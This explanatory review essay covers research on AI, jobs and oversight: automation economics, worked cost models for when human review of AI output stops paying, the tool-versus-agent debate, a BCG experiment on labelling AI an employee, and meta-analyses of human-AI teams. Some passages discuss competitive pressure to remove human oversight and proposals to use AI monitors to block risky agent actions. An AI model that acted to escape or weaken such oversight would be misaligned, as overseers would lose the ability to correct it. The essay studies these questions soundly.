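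Brynjolfsson argues that a company has to share income and decisions with many people because it can't own what is in an engineer's head, and no one person can hold all the knowledge a business needs. Once a machine holds that knowledge, somebody can own it, copy it and concentrate it in a few hands. A society could still tax the owners and distribute the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to object if the owners later stopped paying. Brynjolfsson calls this a "trap" because people without power would have no way to gain it.

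He also thinks imitation creates less wealth. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value the economy has created since then came from new goods and services. This argument is less persuasive if AI can do research, because a machine that imitated a good scientist could help invent new goods as well as make the old ones.

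Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why too much effort still goes into replacing workers. Researchers like to copy human abilities because humans have already shown that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the business, and payroll is the largest cost at almost every company. Governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. When someone loses a job, some of the harm falls on their family and town rather than on the employer.

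One of Brynjolfsson's examples of technology that helped workers is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers. Air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. This supports O'Reilly's metaphor, but only as long as the aircraft needs a pilot. Brynjolfsson adds in a note that most aircraft on US Navy carriers are likely to be unmanned in future.

### When automating one job opens another

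Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, replied that it matters less whether a technology automates a task than whose task it automates. If only a few highly paid people can do the task, automating it may open the work to everyone else.

In a numerical version of their model, a product worth $100 requires two tasks of an hour each, and only specialists can do the first task well. Firms therefore hire specialists to do both, and each specialist makes one product in two hours. Everyone else earns $60 for two hours of work elsewhere. If AI can do the first task for $50 per product, a newcomer without the specialist skill can spend both hours on the second task. Splitting the job wastes a quarter of the output, so the newcomer and the AI make 1.5 products, worth $150. After paying $75 for the AI, the firm has $75 left and can offer the newcomer more than $60, so newcomers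 can gain from AI designed to replace specialists.

Specialists are in a weaker bargaining position, even though each still produces $100, compared with $75 for a newcomer after deducting the cost of the AI. The firm now has an alternative to specialists, which it can use to bargain down any premium they earned. Agrawal and colleagues show that this can happen even if the firm never adopts the AI. Their model supports Brynjolfsson on this point, and anyone who looked only at the software that firms use would miss the effect.

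The paper's real example is the London taxi driver. Most drivers studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets, and phones now provide that knowledge free. Much as with ride-hailing in the United States, taxi drivers earned less, and many more people could earn money by driving. The paper opens with a less encouraging example, the automatic telephone switch. An undertaker named Almon Strowger invented it, allegedly because a local operator was redirecting his calls to her husband, who was also an undertaker. More than 200,000 Americans once worked as switchboard operators, an occupation that has almost disappeared.

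Agrawal and colleagues assume that people without the special skill outnumber the specialists, that firms can sell everything the newcomers make at the same price, and that the newcomers can claim much of the gain. Most important, they assume AI does only the first task. If it could also do the second, nobody would need to hire the newcomers. So their reply counters the view that automation always harms workers, but it does little to answer Brynjolfsson's worry about much more capable AI.

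### Wages when computing can do all essential work

AI that could do every task would be artificial general intelligence (AGI) by almost any definition. OpenAI's definition requires AI to work autonomously and outperform people at most valuable work, which excludes an excellent assistant that needs constant direction and a system that does the work of only one profession. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as AI that could do all the valuable work people do, given enough compute, even if using it that way would be extremely expensive. This definition covers more work than OpenAI's but doesn't require AI to outperform people.

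Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work is desirable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He gives literature, hospitality and the work of academic economists as possible examples. He proves that if compute grows without limit, machines eventually come to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

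Wages do not fall to zero in this economy. Suppose replicating an hour of an electrician's work takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce $3 of output. An hour of the electrician's time then saves $30 of compute, so a firm will pay up to $30 for it. Above that wage, the firm would use the compute instead. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate that work, so firms have not automated it.

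Labour's share of income does fall toward zero as compute grows. If 100 people can each do the work of 10 units of compute, together they are worth 1,000 units. They receive half of all income when the economy also has 1,000 units of compute, but only 1 percent when it has 99,000, though they still earn $30 an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, while the world's computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. The share of income going to several billion people would then be too small to measure.

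In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo argues that some people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so if they stay in the wider economy, their work must be worth at least as much there. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that the AGI economy can outbid it for, although he expects AGI to expand the supply of both. The result also applies only to total wages, so an electrician can lose a great deal while others gain.

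How abruptly this happens depends on whether compute or algorithms limit AI. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can automate a task at once, and pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only people with that skill could do. Later improvements in algorithms also affect pay. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for electrical work alone would roughly halve electricians' pay, but one that halved it for every kind of work would leave their pay unchanged, because each unit of compute would also produce twice as much.

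Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous argument possible. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's AGI economy hardly anyone would notice. His title refers to this difference, which the economic terms leave out.

### When a human check stops paying

In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI agent that can't solve a problem requests help. Real systems also make mistakes they don't detect, and one reason to keep a person involved is to catch them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong.

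Suppose an AI agent writes a report for $25, and an undetected error costs $2,000. A person can check the report for $20 and catches 80 percent of errors. If 5 percent of reports contain an error, an unchecked report costs $25 plus 5 percent of $2,000, or $125 on average. With checking, only 1 percent of reports still contain an error, so the average cost is $45 plus 1 percent of $2,000, or $65. The check therefore saves $60 per report. If the AI improves until only 1 percent of its reports contain an error, and the checker still catches 80 percent of errors, an unchecked report costs $45 on average and a checked one costs $49, so the firm saves money by dismissing the checker.

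The two options cost the same when the error rate equals the price of the check divided by the amount it saves per error. Here that is $20 divided by 80 percent of $2,000, or 1.25 percent. In this example, a machine can work by itself if it is right at least 98.75 percent of the time, which is a lower standard than the near-flawless performance Acemoglu and colleagues argue is necessary.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an error costs $200,000, perhaps because the report certifies a building's wiring, checking is worthwhile until the AI makes fewer than one error in 8,000 reports. The threshold also depends on the checker. Someone who reads 99 good reports for every bad one may stop reading carefully, and if they catch only 40 percent of errors, a $20 check is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2.5 percent.

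A person can lose the job of checking reports long before the AI reaches the threshold. At an error rate of 2 percent, a report costs $65 unchecked and $53 with a human check. If a second AI system can check reports for $1 each and catches half of the errors, the cost falls to $46. The firm will choose the second AI even though it is a worse checker than the person. This saving depends on the second AI not making the same mistakes as the first, which is risky to assume if the systems are similar.

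Firms may also stop checking AI's work sooner than everyone else would want. Suppose a customer bears $1,500 of the $2,000 loss from an error and the firm bears $500. At an error rate of 3 percent, an unchecked report costs the firm $40 on average and a checked one costs it $48, so it doesn't check. With the customer's losses included, the unchecked report costs $85 and the checked one $57, so a firm that had to compensate its customers in full would keep the checker. Whether people stay in charge of AI therefore depends partly on who is liable for its mistakes.

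### Can AI stay a tool?

All of these models assume that somebody decides how much freedom AI has. AI safety researchers had argued about that decision for years before economists took it up, mostly out of concern about catastrophe rather than jobs. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed one organisation's approach in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute wanted to make superintelligent AI safe by giving it the right goals, and Karnofsky objected that it had overlooked a simpler possibility, an AI without goals.

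Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these two steps, so even a very intelligent system could stop after the calculation and explain its recommendation. This definition of a tool is narrower than one that includes any system a person directs and judges, because it excludes software that takes actions, even under close supervision.

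Karnofsky had already heard the objection that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the world would need security measures to stop them. This is a fair reply to the organisation he was reviewing, but it also implies that someone would have to enforce the use of tool AI.

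The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen discusses the competitive pressure to remove people in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that users want outcomes more than advice, and that people who ask for directions would rather be driven there. Keeping people involved also slows the process. If human approval takes half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, a limit that a competitor can avoid by removing the person.

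Chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess is unusually favourable to machines because the rules never change and everyone agrees on who won. By contrast, a firm that asks for a report on whether to open a new branch may not know for years whether the report was right.

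Branwen's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent. He argues that a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more than one that passively takes what it is given. He adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can decline to act. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when to decline, which people who favour tools doubt. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

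He has mostly turned out to be right, as AI companies now sell agents for everything from programming to booking holidays. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because their users want them. It adds that engineers can't simply choose to make a docile tool, because AI trained to be more effective tends to behave more like an agent.

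### The claim that nobody can choose

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In the 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written", its founders argue that societies discover technologies more than they choose them. They point out that inventors often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, and that isolated civilisations developed similar tools and institutions. They expect AI that fully replaces workers to be more productive than AI that assists them, so they think somebody will build it and any country that refuses will fall behind. They conclude that people can affect when full automation arrives but not whether it does.

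The figures from Ide and Talamàs's model give this argument some support. A country that limited AI to assisting people would produce $87 per person while its neighbour produced $326, a large loss to accept for long. But in the same model, most people in the first country might prefer the limit unless they owned some of the computers. Whether a government keeps the limit would then depend on politics, military rivalry and trade, and the history of inventions is weak evidence about those. Mechanize's examples are stronger evidence that people will discover a technology than that they will use it without restriction. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because its business is automating work.

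Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks governments can still choose which kind of AI gets built. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a chatbot that answers questions on every subject may have little autonomy. He would let companies build powerful systems with one or two of these properties, but use limits on compute and strict legal liability to stop them from combining all three. The proposal assumes that very capable agents will continue to need large amounts of compute, that officials can monitor the chips, and that the leading countries will agree.

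In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without acting on it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. Such a system could help human scientists. It could also supervise AI agents by estimating whether an action is likely to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. The design assumes that a system can become highly capable without acquiring goals, which Branwen and the website both doubt. If people mainly used it to supervise agents, it would make AI workers safer but would not preserve human jobs.

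In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject general AI for a different reason. They think generality is a poor engineering goal because no learning method is best at every problem, and a system with limited resources that trains on unrelated tasks may get worse at each of them. They write that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". They also criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an endless list of tasks. They would rather measure how quickly a system learns a new task.

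Goldfeder and colleagues want specialised AI systems that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do. They do not propose a return to tools that would keep people in charge or protect jobs. The evidence for specialisation is mixed. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is a very successful specialist, but Ide and Talamàs cite 2023 research in which the general-purpose model GPT-4 beat specialised models on medical tests and many financial tasks. Even if specialists turn out to be better, they can work alone as easily as generalists can. An airline could buy one system to inspect its aircraft, another to order parts and a third to make repairs, leaving no work for its mechanics.

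## Experiments on labelling AI a tool or an employee

Human review of AI's work is worth paying for only if the reviewer is careful. If O'Reilly is right that the label changes how people act, managers might check an AI "employee" differently from an AI tool. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), tested this in January 2026. On average, the label made no significant difference to how many errors managers caught, how often they asked for another reviewer, or whom they held accountable. It did seem to affect managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Much of the coverage has reported that group's results as if they applied to all managers.

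### How common AI employees are

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31 percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said AI agents appear on an organisation or workflow chart. The sample came from a commercial network of experts and included many people at large companies, so the figures probably overstate how common these practices are among all employers.

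The paper illustrates an "AI employee" with an agent called Heath Ledger in the finance department of a mid-sized firm. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay them, but a manager must approve each payment. Heath Ledger is an AI worker when it chases a supplier for missing paperwork with nobody involved, but closer to a tool when it drafts a memo for a manager to approve. Wiles and colleagues count it as an employee because the firm has given it a formal role.

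The software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like people, then withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash, according to *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Managers in the survey whose leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate were keener to adopt it, but they worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a tool were also keen, but not as worried. This is only a correlation, and leaders who present AI as an employee may be more likely to be planning job cuts.

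### What the experiment found on average

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Managers in one group, chosen at random, were told that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. A second group was told that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents were the same across the groups.

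With the tool label, managers caught 41 percent of the planted errors, about half the 80 percent assumed in the worked example of a human check. About 70 percent of the passages they flagged were errors. The paper combines these two measures into an accuracy score called F1, which is high only when both are high. The AI-employee label lowered the average score by 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Given the margin of error, an average drop of more than about 4 points is unlikely. The effect on requests for another reviewer is less certain and could plausibly be anything from a 6-point fall to an 11-point rise.

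The label also had no significant average effect on managers' confidence in signing off the documents, their worry about job security or their interest in adopting AI. However, the AI-employee label raised the share who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58 percent with the tool label.

About a quarter of the managers in the tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, which limits the null result, because a label that people don't notice can't have much effect. The experiment also varied more than the label. The tool group read that they had "recently started" using the tool and that the manager had used AI to write the drafts, while the other group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had written the drafts. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from familiarity with the system or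 from who did the drafting, as well as from the word "employee".

### Managers whose companies list AI on their charts

The table compares all managers with those whose companies list AI agents. It shows changes relative to the tool label, in percentage points or points of the F1 score.

| | All managers: tool label | All managers: change with AI-employee label | Companies that list AI: tool label | Companies that list AI: change with AI-employee label | Companies that list AI: change with human-employee label |
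|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 48 | 0 | 44 | −7 | +5 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | 0 | 37% | −7 | +5 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 46% | +2 | 50% | +22 | −14 |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59% | −1 | 51% | −9 | +6 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 | 19% | +8 | No AI involved |

At companies that list AI, the AI-employee label cut accuracy by 16 percent and raised requests for another reviewer by 44 percent. The drop in accuracy is costly but not catastrophic. In the earlier example, where a check costs $20 and an undetected error costs $2,000, if reviewers caught 30 percent of errors instead of 37 percent, the error rate at which a check pays for itself would rise from 2.7 to 3.3 percent.

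The increase in requests for another reviewer is harder to interpret. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers were "passing the buck", but most of them had good reason to ask. The experiment rewarded managers who asked for another reviewer after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who asked after catching more than half, and most caught fewer than half. At companies that list AI, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers who decided correctly whether to ask by roughly 17 percentage points, which suggests that most of the extra requests were justified. In an office, they would still take up a colleague's time. The experiment did not include the second review, so it can't show whether the final documents would have been better or worse.

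The weight these results deserve depends partly on whether the researchers planned to look at this group. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), is dated 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment began. Its public text lists the main outcomes but does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. According to *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil's newsletter post about a later version of the paper, this was not the main comparison the researchers had registered. But they asked about the charts before the experiment, so the label can't have influenced the answers.

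The group is also small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at companies that list AI, about 190 did, or roughly 60 for each label. If the label had the same effect at both kinds of company, chance would produce a difference as large as the one in accuracy about 3 times in 100, the one in review requests about 4 times in 1,000, and the one in accountability 6 to 8 times in 100. The result for review requests is the strongest, but the paper examines more than 20 outcomes and also divides managers by AI use, industry and company size, so even that result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

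Even if the effects are real, the charts may not cause them, because companies that list AI on their organisation charts differ from the rest. Among their managers, 31 percent work at companies with more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17 percent of other managers, and they are more often middle managers than directors or executives. They also use AI more, and their leaders are more likely to call it a teammate, but also more likely to call it a tool. Wiles and colleagues found that none of daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size explained the pattern, but they did not report the same check for seniority. The researchers randomly assigned labels but not organisation charts, so the experiment can't show that adding an AI agent to a company's chart would make its managers less careful.

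### The accountability gap

Wiles and colleagues think that managers check less because they feel less responsible. A manager who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet usually treats it as their own. But Wiles told the HR magazine HCAMag (*The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*) that "if you were to start calling your spreadsheet Steve", you might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake. Some companies already talk about AI this way. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes one where people ask why an agent named Kevin made a mistake.

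An employer can retrain, discipline or dismiss a human employee who makes a mistake, so it makes some sense for a manager to pass on part of the responsibility. An employer can't do the same to an AI like Kevin. One manager told the researchers that a company would not give AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, yet still said that the mistake was "on the technology". The paper calls the gap between who feels responsible and whom a company can hold responsible an "accountability wedge".

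If managers relax whenever a subordinate has done the work, they should also check less when the drafts are labelled as a human employee's work. At companies that list AI, managers given that label seemed to check slightly more and ask for help less often, though these estimates may be noise in a group this small. The paper's formal comparison with the human label is weaker than it looks, because it uses the same equation as the comparison with the tool label and assumes that the human label has the same effect at every company. It therefore gives exactly the same figure for how much the AI-employee effect differs between the two kinds of company.

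The results count against the rival explanation that managers simply trust an AI employee more. Managers who trusted ALEX-3 would have no reason to ask for more reviewers, and the label did not raise their confidence in signing off. But managers answered the question about accountability after checking, so some may have checked badly for another reason, such as boredom, and then blamed the AI to excuse themselves.

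A different set of experiments found that people can hold a worker more responsible for a mistake when the worker's teammate is AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had about 1,800 people across four studies consider mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, such as rejecting loan applicants from a protected group. The first member was a person, the second was either an AI system or another person, and the descriptions did not say who had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the first member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the second was AI. They did so even when asked to imagine being that person.

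Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. Participants thought AI had less freedom to act than a person, so they expected the human to step in. The studies, which were not preregistered, compared AI with a human partner rather than an AI tool with an AI employee, so they don't directly contradict Wiles and colleagues. The two sets of results may even be consistent. If people excuse AI because they think it only follows instructions, a company that gives AI a job title and some authority could shift the blame back towards the AI. The same could happen without a new label as agents do more work alone.

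### Why the published figure is 18 percent

BCG's summary of the study, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports a larger effect than the paper's 16 percent. It says managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the researchers described the AI as an employee. The figures probably differ because the 16 percent is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. The share of planted errors that managers caught fell by 7 points from 37 percent, a drop of about 19 percent, and small changes to the analysis could turn that into 18. The figures have barely changed in later versions of the paper. HCAMag gives 16 percent for the July 2026 version, and Heil gives 17 percent for a more recent one, with the same changes in review requests and accountability.

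The more serious problem is that BCG's summary omits that the figure applies only to managers at companies that list AI. O'Donnell (2026) repeated the 18 percent without that limit in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, and concluded that a name matters "a lot". Rogelberg reported that the AI-employee label also made participants more worried about losing their jobs and less trusting of how their employer would use AI. In the paper, those links come from the survey. In the experiment, the label changed worry about job security by less than one point. An executive who read only the coverage would reasonably conclude that the label makes any manager careless, but the best estimate for most managers is no effect.

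### Does calling AI a teammate help people accept it?

Some companies give AI a name and a job title because they hope staff will accept it more readily. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues report in BCG's summary of their research that the employee label did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI in the experiment. About 89 percent of managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt it, which left little room for an increase.

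*What's in a Name* (2026), published in the journal *Human Factors*, distinguishes between seeing an AI system as a teammate and being told that it is one, which companies may confuse. People who already saw an AI system as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to accept it. When the researchers presented AI as a teammate, the label was linked to lower acceptance on some measures, after controlling for how much of a mind people attributed to the system. The total effect could still be positive, because the label may also lead people to attribute more of a mind to AI. But the result gives employers reason to doubt that they can create a sense of partnership by calling AI a teammate.

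*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like new employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. Fuller also wants people to remain responsible for oversight and risk, and Wiles and colleagues likewise recommend a named human owner for every agent. A company could follow both Fuller's advice and BCG's by giving agents job descriptions without treating them as able to take the blame. Neither Fuller nor Wiles and colleagues test whether a named owner restores careful checking.

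### Hiring and investment decisions

O'Reilly's claim is more about executives' plans than managers' proofreading, and the experiment covers those plans only briefly. The researchers asked managers whether their company should hire more staff or spend the same money on improving the AI system. When the AI was labelled a tool, 88 percent chose to improve it. Labelling it an employee changed that share by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and made no noticeable difference at companies that list AI. The researchers therefore found no sign that the word "employee" makes managers think of AI as a substitute for staff.

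The researchers also asked managers how much authority an assistant like the one in the experiment should have. With the tool label, 43 percent would let it make at least some decisions without human intervention. Labelling it an AI employee, ALEX-3, raised this share by about 6 points, which could easily be chance. Labelling it a human employee, Alex, raised it by 23 points, although Alex and ALEX-3 had the same place on the chart and had produced the same drafts.

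These answers are weak evidence about real budgets. The managers had read one short description and had no money at stake, and only about a fifth of those surveyed were executives. Because 88 percent already favoured AI, the label could have lowered the figure but could not have raised it much. The question also did not cover whether a company uses AI to automate its existing work or to take on harder problems, which is the choice that interests O'Reilly.

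A study of 199 startup founders by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning comes closer to real decisions about how to organise a company. According to Buteau's summary in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, whether founders adopt AI depends as much on their willingness to delegate as on what they believe it can do. That leaves room for a label to influence them, but the study did not examine what the AI was called. No experiment has given executives the same system under different names and tracked what they automated, bought or hired for, so O'Reilly's claim about their choices remains untested.

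## Trials of people working with AI assistance

Calling an AI system an employee made no measurable difference to most managers, but how a system shares work with its user may matter much more. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, sort tools on that basis. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, work without oversight and replace the user's expertise. Collaboration tools, such as chainsaws and word processors, help only people who bring some expertise of their own. (David Autor is one of the economists behind "pro-worker AI", and James Manyika is an executive at Google.)

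They argue that an automation tool has to be almost faultless because nobody is there to correct it. Few people would tolerate a lift that regularly got stuck between floors. A collaboration tool only has to improve its user's work, as a laser level helps a builder frame a house more squarely than by eye. As long as AI is fallible, companies should build it to work with doctors, teachers and builders rather than to replace them.

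Autor and Manyika add that a machine that falls short of full automation also makes a bad assistant. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They stalled an aircraft that was still able to fly. Many newer airliners also have a head-up display, a transparent screen that puts flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot is still flying the plane, so there is no sudden handover if the display fails. Airlines have found fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when an automatic system lands the plane. So O'Reilly's jet plane can contain both a machine that replaces the pilot's skill and one that adds to it.

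The standard for automation is probably too strict. Autor and Manyika themselves mention self-checkout tills and automated airline phone lines, which businesses use even though they don't outperform people. The standard for collaboration may be too lenient, because AI, unlike a stethoscope, can often do the work alone and might do it better than a person and AI together. In August 2025 Autor and Manyika thought AI would not be ready to take over expert work for most of the next decade, and their advice depends heavily on that forecast.

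### Radiologists who did no better with AI

Autor and Manyika's main example is an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2024, which gave radiologists predictions from an AI diagnostic tool called CheXpert. The tool by itself was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Autor and Manyika write that accuracy "declined", but the sentence they quote from the researchers supports only the claim that it did not rise.

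The radiologists did not know when to trust the tool, often overriding its confident predictions and giving up their own better judgement when it was uncertain. Autor and Manyika blame the design. CheXpert was built to read scans as a radiologist does, but it had no access to the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also use, and doctors who disagreed with it could not ask it to explain its predictions. They may be right, but showing it would take a trial of a redesigned tool. For now, the result weakens the case for collaboration, because most of these radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied the tool's predictions.

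Autor and Manyika also cite research in which other doctors did better. On 2,133 difficult medical cases, doctors and AI models together were more accurate than either alone. They tended to miss different things, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes.

### The pair against the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out which result is more typical. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older programs that classify or predict rather than write text.

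The table gives their results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it.

| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
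| Same, in tasks that required a choice between options | −0.27 |
| Same, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 |
| Same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but an employer who cared only about performance would usually have done better to use the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture or a document while AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

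The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because even if a person and an AI system are equally good, one will score higher by luck, and the pair has to beat that score. But luck is unlikely to explain the large gap between the last two rows of the table.

One team of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and people with AI's advice 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent, and people with AI's advice 90 percent. The people identifying birds must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance on their own, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

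This suggests why the case for pairing people with AI weakens as AI improves. Suppose AI gets 90 of every 100 cases right, and a person who reviews its answers corrects half of the 10 mistakes. The review improves accuracy only if the person spoils fewer than 5 of the 90 correct answers, or one in 18. If AI gets 99 cases right and the person still corrects half of its mistakes, the threshold falls to about one in 200. The reviewer has to be much more careful to avoid lowering accuracy, and the employer pays for the review either way. People remain useful for longer where they know something the AI doesn't, such as what a patient said in the corridor.

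Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Without the most unusual experiments, the shortfall drops to 0.20. The 0.35 shortfall is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so there is no good evidence that it has grown.

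Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included AI working alone. Most researchers still don't measure how well AI performs without a person, which an employer would need to know before replacing someone. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models that companies have since replaced.

In experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, people performed better than in other experiments, and so did the pair relative to the better partner alone. That fits the advice to design for collaboration, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

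The researchers also worked with AI on this analysis, and AI agents acted as workers for most of the review. The agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the figures, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from a different company agreed with 90 percent of the decisions from the first screening and 83 percent of those from the full reading. The agents' mistakes could affect the totals, but the main result matches that of the 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

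### Customer service staff

Laboratory experiments often use small, artificial tasks. The best-known study of a real workplace, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed a company that gave its customer support staff an AI assistant in stages. This allowed the researchers to compare staff who had the assistant with staff still waiting for it, though the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports an average productivity gain of 14 to 15 percent, and 34 percent for novices. The assistant belonged to a first generation of tools that offered text and left the actions to people.

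*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment with an AI assistant for customer service staff on Alibaba's shopping platform. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and staff could use, edit or ignore the suggestion. They replied faster with it. Customers' ratings rose most for the fifth of staff who had performed worst before the experiment, but fell for the fifth who had performed best. So software that only gives advice can still make an expert's work worse. The experiment can't show how much use would have been best, because staff chose when to use the assistant.

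These results suggest that AI narrows the gap between good and bad workers, and an experiment outside any company partly confirms this. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) randomly gave some of 1,174 adults an AI assistant for a business problem. The assistant narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education while they had access to it. Education still affected how well people used the assistant and how well they did in a later exercise without it.

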